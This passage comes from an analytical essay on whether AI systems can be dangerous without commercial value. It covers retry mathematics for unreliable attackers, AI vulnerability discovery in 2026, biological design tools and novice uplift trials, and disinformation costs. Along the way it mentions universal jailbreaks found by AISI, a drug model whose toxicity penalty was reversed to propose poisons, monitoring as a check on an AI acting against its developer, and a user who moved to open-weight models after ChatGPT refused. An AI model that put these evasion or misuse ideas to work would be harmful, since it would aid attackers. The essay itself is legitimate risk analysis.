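- *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) suggests that hazardous biological knowledge and the tendency to refuse may be independent. The most capable models in its tests often had lower safety scores.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from small samples and inconsistent tests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that the correlation between two safety measures was −0.64 across seven models and 0.02 across 18. Across those 18, the median correlation between safety benchmarks was only 0.22, so "safety" may not be a single quality. Results also depend on the scoring method. One safety test's correlation with MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, was between 0.66 and 0.82 when scored one way and between 0.04 and 0.32 when scored another.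 So some safety scores follow capability closely, but less consistently than hazardous knowledge did in the three fields that Ren and colleagues tested.

AISI's plausible explanation is that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them. Its testers took ten minutes to find a jailbreak for biological requests that worked on one leading model, and over seven hours to find one for another leading model released six months later. Developers who make a model more capable tend to give it hazardous knowledge too, whether they want to or not, but they have to choose to work on safeguards.

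If danger depends on both capability and propensity, it should correlate with value less strongly than capability does. Suppose capability correlates with value at 0.9, and propensity is unrelated to either. If we define danger as an equal blend of capability and propensity, its correlation with value is 0.9 divided by the square root of two, or about 0.64.

Considering propensity mostly doesn't help the case that a dangerous system could have no economic value. An equal blend of capability and propensity would rate an incompetent system with terrible inclinations as fairly dangerous, when in fact it would try to cause a catastrophe and fail. A system needs some minimum capability before its propensity matters. Above that minimum, differences in propensity mainly determine which capable systems are dangerous. They give us more examples of systems that are valuable and safe, which Hoel's reader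 never denied could exist.

AISI's tests also support the point that propensity matters less when a person intends the harm. For every system it tested, AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Capability therefore still determines most of the danger when an attacker is skilled and determined, and the high correlations remain the relevant ones, though they are less relevant to harm that nobody intends.

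### What a correlation of 0.8 leaves open

Even if the premises hold as general tendencies, they support only the conclusion that value and danger tend to rise together. In the earlier invented example of a thousand systems, where the correlation between value and danger is 0.8, about 44 of the hundred most dangerous systems would not be among the hundred most valuable.

Most of those 44 would fall just short of the cutoff, and about 30 would still be in the most valuable quarter. A rule that covered only the most valuable systems would therefore do much better with a lower cutoff, as the table shows.

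| Correlation between value and danger | Most dangerous 100: number missed if the rule covers the most valuable 100 | Number missed if it covers the most valuable 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 68 | 41 |
| 0.8 | 44 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 31 | 4 |

The rule would also work better against the most dangerous systems. With a correlation of 0.8, about nine of the *ten* most dangerous would be among the hundred most valuable. This is probably the best defence of the conclusion, because catastrophes are more likely to come from those ten than from the hundredth most dangerous system. However, the one outside the hundred most valuable could still cause a disaster.

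Real systems, however, are not random draws from a bell curve. A few companies earn most of the revenue. The models in these studies are also a biased sample, because researchers mostly test general-purpose models that developers have released, usually hoping to make money. The sample would not include a worm or a secret military program. And because people choose what to build, a group could make something destructive with no commercial use even if usefulness and danger are strongly correlated among other people's products.

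"The most dangerous tenth" is also only a ranking, so the systems in it may not be very dangerous. If all thousand systems were spam filters, even the most dangerous hundred could not cause a catastrophe, and it would not matter if a rule missed 44 of them. But if 300 of the thousand systems could cause a catastrophe, a rule that covered only the most valuable hundred would miss at least 200 of them, however strong the correlation between value and danger.

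## Why an attacker can use an unreliable system that nobody would buy

An attack and a paid job can require the same skill but very different levels of reliability. Customers usually pay for work that is right nearly every time. An AI agent that passed one project in twenty would have beaten the Remote Labor Index record of February 2026, but few clients would rehire a freelancer with that success rate. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. For example, a burglar whose master key opened one door in twenty could expect to get into about five houses on a street of a hundred.

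### Trying until it works

Suppose an AI system succeeds at a task with probability p each time it tries. It fails with probability 1 − p, so the chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k tries is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 64% after 20 tries and 99.4% after 100. The first success takes 20 tries on average. Raising the success rate from 5% to 95% would turn a useless product into a good one, but an attacker whose tries were free would save only a little time.

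The attacker needs three conditions for this to work:

- **Tries are cheap.** If a try costs $2 and one in 20 works, a success costs $40 on average. If a try costs $50,000, a success costs $1 million.
- **Success is recognisable.** The burglar knows at once when a door opens. Someone with a hundred plausible plans for a robbery, five of which would work, can't tell which five.
- **Failure goes unpunished.** The burglar must be able to try 20 doors without a neighbour calling the police.

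The formula also requires every try to have the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Suppose instead that the key opens one make of lock 10% of the time and never opens another, and that each make is on half the houses in town. The average success rate is still 5%, but a burglar who wants to get into one particular house has only about a 50% chance, even after a hundred tries. Likewise, repeated tries help an attacker only with tasks that the system can sometimes do.

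Honest customers can also retry when these conditions hold. A programmer with good automated tests can ask a model for 20 versions of a program and keep the one that passes. Most customers can't do this because checking is a large part of the work. An accountant would more or less have to prepare a tax return herself to find the one correct version among 20.

The clearest advantage for criminals is that their failures mostly harm other people. A shop would lose most of its business if its chatbot offended 95 of every 100 customers, but a fraudster loses almost nothing when 95 of every 100 recipients delete his email.

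### When a failed try exposes the attacker

Now suppose that each failed try carries a probability q of exposing the attacker, which ends the attempt. A try can end in three ways. It succeeds with probability p, it fails and exposes the attacker with probability (1 − p)q, or it fails unnoticed and the attacker tries again. Unnoticed failures only delay the outcome, so the chance of succeeding before exposure is:

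p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The table compares a system that succeeds 5% of the time with one that succeeds half the time.

| Chance that a failed try exposes the attacker | Chance of succeeding first, if 5% of tries work | Chance of succeeding first, if 50% of tries work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% | 99% |
| 5% | 51% | 95% |
| 20% | 21% | 83% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 67% |
| 100% | 5% | 50% |

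An attacker whose failures go unnoticed can keep trying until an unreliable system succeeds, so the system eventually works as well as a more reliable one. But if every failure exposes the attacker, they get only one try and need reliability as much as any customer does. Good monitoring therefore hinders attackers with unreliable systems most. It would also hinder an AI system acting against its developer's wishes, since the developer could shut it down after one exposed attempt.

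The risk a hacker takes with each failed attempt depends on the task. A hacker looking for flaws in a program can usually work on a private copy, where nobody sees the failures. Trying to break into a bank's live network is much riskier, because each failed attempt may leave traces that the bank's security staff can find.

### Chains of steps

The main objection to this is that a catastrophe usually takes many steps, and every one has to work. If each of ten steps succeeds 80% of the time, all ten succeed only 11% of the time. To have an even chance of completing all ten, an attacker would need about 93% reliability at each step. On this view, an attacker, much like an employer, needs a system that can get through a long task without ruining it.

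But the 11% figure is for one try per step. If the attacker can recognise a failed step and try it up to three times, each step succeeds 99.2% of the time and the whole chain 92% of the time. The risk of exposure then matters more than the number of steps. With unlimited tries, the ten-step chain succeeds 88% of the time if each failed try has a 5% chance of exposing the attacker, and 31% of the time if that chance is 50%.

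A single step that the attacker can't retry can remove these advantages. If nine steps are almost certain to work and the last works 5% of the time, the whole plan works about 5% of the time. The number of steps therefore matters less than whether any difficult step is one the attacker can't repeat, can't check or can't fail at without being noticed.

Some kinds of attack can work even if most attempts fail. Scam emails, password guessing and the search for software flaws all allow a great many attempts that each take little effort. Other attacks require a series of steps to succeed. To black out a region, an attacker would probably have to get into a power company's network, learn how its equipment works, stay hidden, and take control of enough sites at once. Making a biological weapon also requires a series of laboratory steps, and a failure there can waste weeks of work and scarce materials.

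Lottery-like harms are usually small. A fraudster who succeeds once may take a few thousand dollars, far below California's threshold for a catastrophe. The exceptions tend to involve something that many victims share. In *There's only so much code* (2026), Dontje and Younan of Cisco's security research group, Talos, recall the flaw in Log4j, free software that was part of almost every large computer network. Many organisations did not know they were using it. That one flaw gave attackers a way into a vast number of systems.

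An attacker can also use AI only for a step where one success in many tries is enough, and do the other steps without it. A skilled gang might need help only with finding a way in, and an AI that fails 19 times in 20 could be good enough for that. An AI acting alone would have to succeed at every step, so the chain argument is a much better reason to doubt that an unreliable AI could cause a catastrophe by itself than to doubt that it could help people cause one.

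### A model that found a flaw in eight runs out of a hundred

The search for software flaws is the best test of this reasoning, because people have used AI for it long enough to leave a record. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan published an early example, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. He had already found a flaw by hand in the part of Linux that shares files over a network. To see whether OpenAI's o3 could find it, he gave the model about 3,300 lines of the relevant code and ran the same request 100 times.

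o3 found the flaw in eight of 100 runs. It reported no flaw in 66, and Heelan counted 28 false alarms, although the three figures add up to 102. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in three of 100 runs, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 never did. At o3's rate, nine runs would give a slightly better than even chance of finding the flaw at least once, and 28 runs would give a 90% chance.

Heelan then made the task harder by supplying about 12,000 lines of code, and o3 found the original flaw in only one of 100 runs. But in the reports from the other runs, he noticed a similar flaw that he had not known about. o3 was too unreliable to depend on for a single-pass inspection of this code, yet it found a new flaw in one of the most widely used pieces of software in the world.

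Each attempt cost little here and failures had no consequences, but successes were harder to recognise. Heelan put the ratio of real findings to noise at about 1 to 50. He could sort them because he was an expert who had been studying this code. A novice might have wasted weeks on the false reports, so the model was most useful to an expert.

It is also a poor example of a system that nobody would buy, because OpenAI was selling access to o3 and Heelan concluded that it could make professional researchers much more efficient. Flaw-finding meets the conditions for retrying whoever does it, so security companies will pay for an unreliable flaw-finder too. This weakens the case that unreliability can make a system worthless to customers but still dangerous, because when an attacker can tolerate failure in a task, some honest customer often can too.

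### A hundred thousand flaws in 2026

If finding flaws were the main obstacle to cyberattacks, 2026 should have been a disastrous year. By mid-November, the security company VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws, over twice the total for 2025 (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*, Clubic). VulnCheck believes researchers found most of them with help from AI.

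The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed at about 1.4%, but the total doubled, so about twice as many flaws were exploited. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives VulnCheck's count as 1,363 exploited flaws by 13 November. Defenders also had less time to react. In 2025, half of exploited flaws had come under attack within 120 days of publication. In the first half of 2026, half had come under attack within 80 days.

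Other counts disagree about how much exploitation has grown. Rosendahl found in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (2026) that recorded flaws had risen by 105% in a year. Additions to the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had risen by 37%, after a 30% rise the year before. Google's researchers found faster growth in exploitation, counting 141 newly disclosed and exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026) in The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

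The percentage may be misleading. Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks these figures, does not divide one count by the other, because more organisations can now register flaws, which inflates the total without any change in attacks. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* adds that some cataloguers have been filling in old records. Lists of exploited flaws also lag behind the attacks, as Hinton (2026) points out in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. They count flaws rather than victims, so a flaw that attackers use against ten thousand companies appears only once.

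Even so, the counts all show that exploitation has increased, though CISA's list has grown far more slowly than the number of flaws discovered. Microsoft announced 975 flaws in its September release, compared with about 100 a month before June. By Talos's count, attackers had exploited three of the 975.

### Why cheap finding has not meant equally cheap harm

Attackers were never short of flaws. They need only enough working ones to reach their targets, and they can use the same one repeatedly. About a third of the exploited flaws in Rosendahl's figures dated from 2025 or earlier, and many organisations are slow to install fixes. An attacker who can already exploit a flaw that most targets share gains little from a thousand new ones.

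Many of the new findings are also worth little to anyone. Trend Micro (2026), a security company, notes that the share of recorded flaws rated critical has roughly halved as the total has grown. Sorting the findings takes skilled work, as it did for Heelan. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six free software projects. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

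Criminals have the same difficulty. Fake attack programs written by AI are now common on code-sharing sites, as Peterson (2026) found in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* while reviewing thousands of them for VulnCheck. A criminal who downloads an attack program from one of these sites therefore has to work out whether it does anything.

Finding a flaw is also only one step in an attack. In May 2026 Google reported the first case it had identified of criminals attacking a previously unknown flaw with a program that AI had apparently helped to write. The AI's part of the work succeeded, but the attack apparently failed. The criminals had planned to use the program widely, but their own mistakes probably got in the way, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that its researchers may also have discovered the plan in time to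 stop it.

Attackers may find it easier to exploit flaws quickly after others find them than to search for flaws themselves. Google's researchers suggest that criminals use AI mostly to turn announced flaws into attacks, since the announcement and the repair both help to locate the problem. A defender's AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust, which makes tools for controlling access to computers. Greig reports that one group was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more were doing so within a week.

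Defenders need a more reliable system than attackers do, because a defender has to find every flaw and an attacker may need only one. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and one AI search has a 5% chance of finding each of them. An attacker who runs the search once has a 64% chance of finding at least one flaw, but a defender who runs it once will miss about 19 of the 20. After a hundred searches, the defender has an 89% chance of having found all 20. If the defender has also repaired them, an attacker will find nothing new.

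Repairing software flaws takes longer than finding them. Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. By early November, Anthropic's public list of flaws in free software held 37,966 findings, of which VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed. The count understates the programme's benefit because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own software without appearing on the list, as Cornelißen notes in *Glasswing* (2026). In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026), Francis deSouza of Google Cloud expects AI to make software harder to attack than ever once developers routinely use it to check new code. Until then, he warns, attackers can use the same abilities against unrepaired software.

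## AI help with chemical and biological weapons

A failed attempt sets back someone making a biological weapon much more than someone searching software for flaws. But a biological weapon could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, and some of the AI models that might help make one are small, free and built by university researchers. This makes biological weapons a good area to look for an AI system that is dangerous but has little economic value, if one exists.

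AI could help in two ways. A chatbot can explain existing knowledge to a novice and suggest why an experiment went wrong, which might help the novice follow a method that experts already have. A *biological design tool* is a specialised model, trained on biological data, that predicts or designs molecules, proteins or genomes, and it might help an expert develop a new method. Chemists have similar tools. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says that chatbots mostly reduce the skill that misuse requires, while some design tools could make deadlier attacks possible.

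### Why a design tool can be cheap and earn nothing

Universities build most of the AI models in biology. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) covers 1,196 biology models, most of them small by current standards. Compute estimates exist for only a few, and range from about 10^17 to 10^24 operations. A training run of 10^24 operations is about a hundredth the size of a frontier run and costs several million dollars, which a rich research institute can afford.

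These tools need less compute because they have less to learn. NTI's *Risky Business* explains that a model that learns only the patterns in proteins doesn't need most of what a chatbot learns (NTI is a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats). Epoch AI thinks a lack of good data limits biological models more than a lack of compute does.

These tools often earn little or no revenue, for two reasons. First, academics usually publish their work and give the software away. In Epoch AI's database, 58% of the models come with free code for running them, and fewer than 4% are available only through a service the developer controls. Second, if a design tool suggests a thousand possible drugs, a company still has to make and test them and run clinical trials, which is where most of the money goes. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (van den Broek, Patel and colleagues, 2025) concluded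 that generative AI had not yet shown clear and consistent value in finding new drugs.

These tools can still be useful. Researchers have built at least 58 other models on ESM-2, a free family of protein models. Companies produce a much larger share of the best-known models than of the rest, and Epoch AI knows little about what drug companies build for their own use.

### The drug model that searched for poisons

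The best-known demonstration of the danger came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) had four authors, two of whom worked for the company, and American government health grants supported the research.

The company's model proposed new molecules and scored them. A good drug has to work without poisoning the patient, so the scoring normally penalised molecules the model predicted would be toxic. The researchers used the same toxicity predictions but reversed the penalty, so that those molecules scored higher.

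The model proposed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours (Suuberg, 2022, *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*). They included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (King's College London, 2022) called the paper reporting these results a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to discover drugs.

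Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug model, but did not show that the new molecules were toxic. Some of the predictions may well have been wrong. Someone with 40,000 untested candidates would still have to find out which ones work, and testing each one would take a laboratory and might kill the tester.

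Even correct predictions might not help an attacker much. Von Csefalvay (2022) objected in *A different shade of grey* that the world already has enough chemical weapons. An attacker who can make one of those doesn't need a new one, and an attacker who can't is unlikely to manage an unfamiliar molecule. New designs could still help someone avoid controls written for known substances, so some danger remains, but the objection suggests that the uplift was much smaller than one would guess from the number 40,000.

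The experiment is also a poor example of danger without usefulness, because drug companies need to predict toxicity to avoid it. The same ability was both useful and dangerous, and it was striking that a small company had it.

### The Global Risk Index

We can't tell from one experiment how common such tools are. In 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe tried to survey the whole field in the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. According to Zakaria (2026), *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the team identified 1,131 tools and narrowed them down to 57 of the most advanced. The 57 covered eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of a pathogen's properties.

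RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 57 tools on their maturity, their availability and the abilities that someone could misuse, then combined the ratings into one score for each tool. It classed 13 tools as "Red", the class of highest concern, and 15 as "Amber", which called for a case-by-case assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 61.5% of the tools in the highest class, or eight of the 13, were fully open source.

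That number of free tools is worrying, but the Index can't show that the most capable tools are especially likely to be free. Availability counts towards the score, so a free tool will tend to rank above an equally capable one that its developer restricts. The 57 finalists are also not a random sample, so we can't conclude that a quarter of all biological AI tools are dangerous.

A Red rating is a judgement about what a tool could contribute to an attack. It doesn't mean that anyone has used the tool to make something harmful. The team recommended testing the priority tools in more depth. Outsiders can't easily check the ratings, because the Index doesn't name the finalists. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, interpret the omission as a precaution against giving attackers a list of tools to seek out.

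### Models that design genomes

Genome design has since produced stronger evidence than the 2022 experiment, because this time scientists made what the AI had designed. IBTimes UK's *AI Creates 16 Brand-New Viral Genomes Never Seen in Nature* (August 2026) reported a study in *Science* in which generative AI had designed 16 complete genomes for new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. Zakaria notes that the viruses infected and killed *E. coli* in the laboratory. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025), which described the work before *Science* published it, says that several were more infectious than the natural viruses they were based on.

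Doctors might one day use viruses like these to treat infections that resist antibiotics, so the research has medical value. It shows that AI can help write a whole working genome, at least for some very simple viruses. A virus that spreads between people would be far harder to design and test, and the research does not show that AI can design one.

Safeguards on specialised tools are rare. Epoch AI found them in 95% of frontier language models but in only 1.4% of the other models in its database. Most biological tools probably don't need safeguards, since even among the Index's finalists, about half required no immediate action. But the Red tools do, and a university group that releases a model for free may not have the staff or money to monitor how people use it.

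Some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, did this for its genome model Evo 2, and the open-weight version of the protein model ESM3 omits certain viral sequences. This is a sensible precaution, but Epoch AI warns that once the weights are public, a user with suitable data may be able to train the missing ability back in. NTI instead recommends managed access, in which developers check who is asking for a tool and offer the riskier ones to fewer people. That would protect the tools better but give up some of the openness that makes them useful to scientists.

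### Trials of chatbots with novices

Researchers can measure a chatbot's uplift by comparing how well one group does with the chatbot and another does with only the internet. Early studies found no clear uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage, too small to distinguish from chance. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, found that much of the research was speculative or had weak methods. The models in those studies are now very old.

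Newer models help novices a great deal with written problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology questions and computer tasks. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, though the comparison is a little unfair because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. The chatbots alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

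The largest laboratory trial so far ran from June to August 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, and is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best chatbots of the time, with the chatbots' biological safety filters switched off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled making a virus. The virus used in the tasks isn't known to cause disease.

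Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the three main tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The chatbot group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but the difference was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. People with chatbots also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

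This is weak evidence that chatbots don't help. Only nine people finished, so one or two more successes in either group would have changed the result a lot. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the chatbot group to succeed. Even if chatbots had doubled the odds of success, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So a large benefit looks unlikely for those models, but a modest one is quite possible.

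A later analysis suggests that bad advice explains some of the failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the chatbot group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them finished the task, which made clumsy laboratory work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and a suitable method. Up to 41% of those 29 finished the task, compared with 21% of the original 56.

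The 41% may overstate how well everyone else would have done, since the people who chose the right materials were probably more capable to begin with. Still, a chatbot can choose materials, because that takes no physical work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift.

The AI company Reflection ran a much smaller trial before releasing its model Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how ten novices using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, a rival Chinese model, wrote plans for a hypothetical biological weapon. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Nobody did any laboratory work, and there was no group without AI, so the trial could only show whether Beam was more dangerous than a model people already had. Because nearly everyone scored zero, it gave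 little evidence even of that. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Why developers added safeguards anyway

In 2025, before any trial had proved that chatbots were dangerous, several developers released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a stricter safety category, AI Safety Level 3. Zhang and colleagues say that Anthropic's own trials contributed to the decision, having shown a notable improvement in participants' planning of how to acquire a biological weapon. Earlier trials of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants.

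The Active Site researchers asked whether they had good evidence of uplift, while the developers asked whether they had good evidence that there was no uplift. A small or inconclusive trial usually provides neither, so their conclusions don't conflict.

An invented example shows why the developers' question can be the right one. Suppose amateurs have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of carrying out an attack that kills a million people, which is 1,000 expected deaths a year. If there is a one in ten chance that a new chatbot doubles that risk, releasing it without safeguards adds 100 expected deaths a year. A trial with 153 participants could easily miss a doubling. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly concludes that the tests are not strong evidence that amateurs could build a biological weapon, but that Anthropic was largely justified in being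 cautious.

The safeguards therefore show that the developers were uncertain and that a mistake would be very harmful, but they don't prove that the models were dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives a rough idea of what result would be worrying. Its forecasters thought that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of an outbreak caused by humans would be about twice as high. The models of mid-2025 probably gave much less than a fivefold uplift.

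Safeguards also limit misuse only of the models that have them. BlueDot Impact reported that, in September 2025, language models from China were about as capable as American ones but complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

### What limits an attacker

People who doubt that AI adds much danger argue that knowledge was never the main obstacle. An attacker also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to test the weapon. Better designs would not have solved most of the problems that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo faced. The cult had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground with a well-known chemical weapon killed 14 people, far fewer than it had hoped.

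Much of the argument is about *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people learn through practice and find hard to write down. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, think the term covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. Handling liquids accurately or keeping equipment sterile takes days or weeks to learn. Working out why an unfamiliar experiment has failed can take years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to a dangerous result need only the basic skills, which thousands of students learn every year.

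The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. Growing cells was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher, but more than half of the participants who had only the internet managed it. But hardly anyone completed all three main tasks, despite unlimited attempts and about 150 hours in the laboratory. These novices had no supervisor to correct them, as students normally do. The two sides mainly disagree about whether AI can replace that supervisor.

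AI is getting better at helping with biological weapons. Even in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that recent models have improved most on difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide a motivated person to a biological weapon. Given how few people finished at Active Site, that claim seems too strong for an ordinary novice using the models of 2025. A RAND researcher told Axios that most of the dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

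Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, so its trial didn't test whether a novice could obtain them, especially if suppliers screen DNA orders. A chatbot can suggest where to buy equipment, but the novice would still have to pay for it.

An AI system can help an attacker most with the steps that are most likely to fail. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of finding a usable design, a 20% chance of getting the laboratory work right and a 10% chance of obtaining the materials. The chance of managing all three is 1.8%. A perfect design tool would raise it only to 2%, while a chatbot that doubled the chance of success in the laboratory would raise it to 3.6%. New chemical designs therefore add little for someone who could use an old one. A state laboratory with skilled staff and plenty of materials, however, might gain most from a design that nobody had thought of.

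Trained people could also benefit from chatbots earlier than novices do. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI help for experts matters more for the worst risks, because experts can recognise bad advice and already have the practical skills. Active Site's trial can't test this, since it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Experts are far fewer than novices, though, and most don't want to hurt anyone.

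### Whether danger follows commercial value

How dangerous a design tool is doesn't depend on how much revenue it earns. A free model from a university may earn nothing and still be among the 13 tools that the Global Risk Index rated Red. The more dangerous tools do seem to be more useful to specialists, because predicting how toxic a molecule is, or how a virus might change, also helps people make drugs and vaccines. Some of those specialists would pay for the tools if they had to, so the tools are not worthless in the sense that matters to Hoel's reader, although most could do only a small part of anyone's job. They are also dangerous mainly in the hands of a capable team, and there is no public evidence that one has contributed to a real attack.

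For chatbots, danger is tied much more closely to commercial value. A novice attacker needs the same patient laboratory help that an inexperienced researcher would like to buy. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all now sell products for scientists (Torres 2026, *No. 024*). OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine tasks, such as interpreting messy experimental data, which is close to what the novices at Active Site struggled with. As these products improve, they will probably become more valuable and more dangerous, much as hazardous knowledge has risen with general capability. For open-weight chatbots, danger is still only loosely linked to revenue.

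General-purpose agents may start to operate specialised tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the Active Site trial, considers the risks of this combination. Zakaria warns that it could make misuse easier, since an agent can do some of the work that now takes an expert. A free design tool would then become more dangerous as general-purpose agents improved, even if nobody changed the tool and its developer still earned nothing from it.

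## Cheap disinformation

Disinformation (false or misleading material that someone spreads on purpose) requires little more than words, pictures and an audience, whereas a biological weapon requires laboratory work. Free open-weight models can write the words. If an AI system could do enormous harm without earning anyone much money, a small model that writes propaganda seems a likely candidate.

An *influence operation* is a coordinated attempt to change what people think or do, usually by organisers who hide their identities. They have to write the material, set up accounts or websites that look genuine, and get the material to an audience. Some of that audience must believe it, and enough of them must act on it to make a difference.

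AI makes disinformation much cheaper to write and helps somewhat with the accounts that post it. For example, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes China-linked users who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins across several social media platforms. It is much less clear that AI helps a campaign find an audience, which the later steps depend on.

### The cost of a million messages

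Suppose a propagandist wants a million short comments. Paying people $6 an hour to write them, at two minutes per comment, would cost $200,000. An open-weight model might process 300 tokens (words or parts of words) per comment, including its instructions. Prices vary, but at an assumed $1 per million tokens, the comments would cost $300.

Nobody has read those comments, however. If a person spends 30 seconds checking each draft, the checking costs far more than the model does.

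| How the propagandist gets a million comments | Total cost |
|---|---|
| People write them all | $200,000 |
| A model drafts them, people check, and a quarter of drafts are usable | $201,200 |
| A model drafts them, people check, and half of drafts are usable | $100,600 |
| A model drafts them, people check, and every draft is usable | $50,300 |
| A model drafts them and nobody checks | $300 |

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) used a more detailed model and got similar results. AI began to save propagandists money once about 25% of its output was usable, and a very reliable language model cut the cost of content by up to 70%. Current language models would probably produce usable comments far more than 25% of the time. A propagandist who doesn't mind some bad comments can also skip checking them, much as a fraudster can ignore the emails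 that fail.

Musser also concluded that a company gains little by monitoring its users for propaganda if they can switch to an open-weight model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar case. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. Other reports from the user mentioned open-weight Chinese models running on computers at the user's organisation.

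That organisation would not have been cheap to run even if its writing had been free, because it employed at least several hundred people. Similarly, a Russian network called Rybar drew up plans for interference in Africa that would cost up to $600,000 a year. The plans included recruiting local agents and organising large events, which a language model can't do.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

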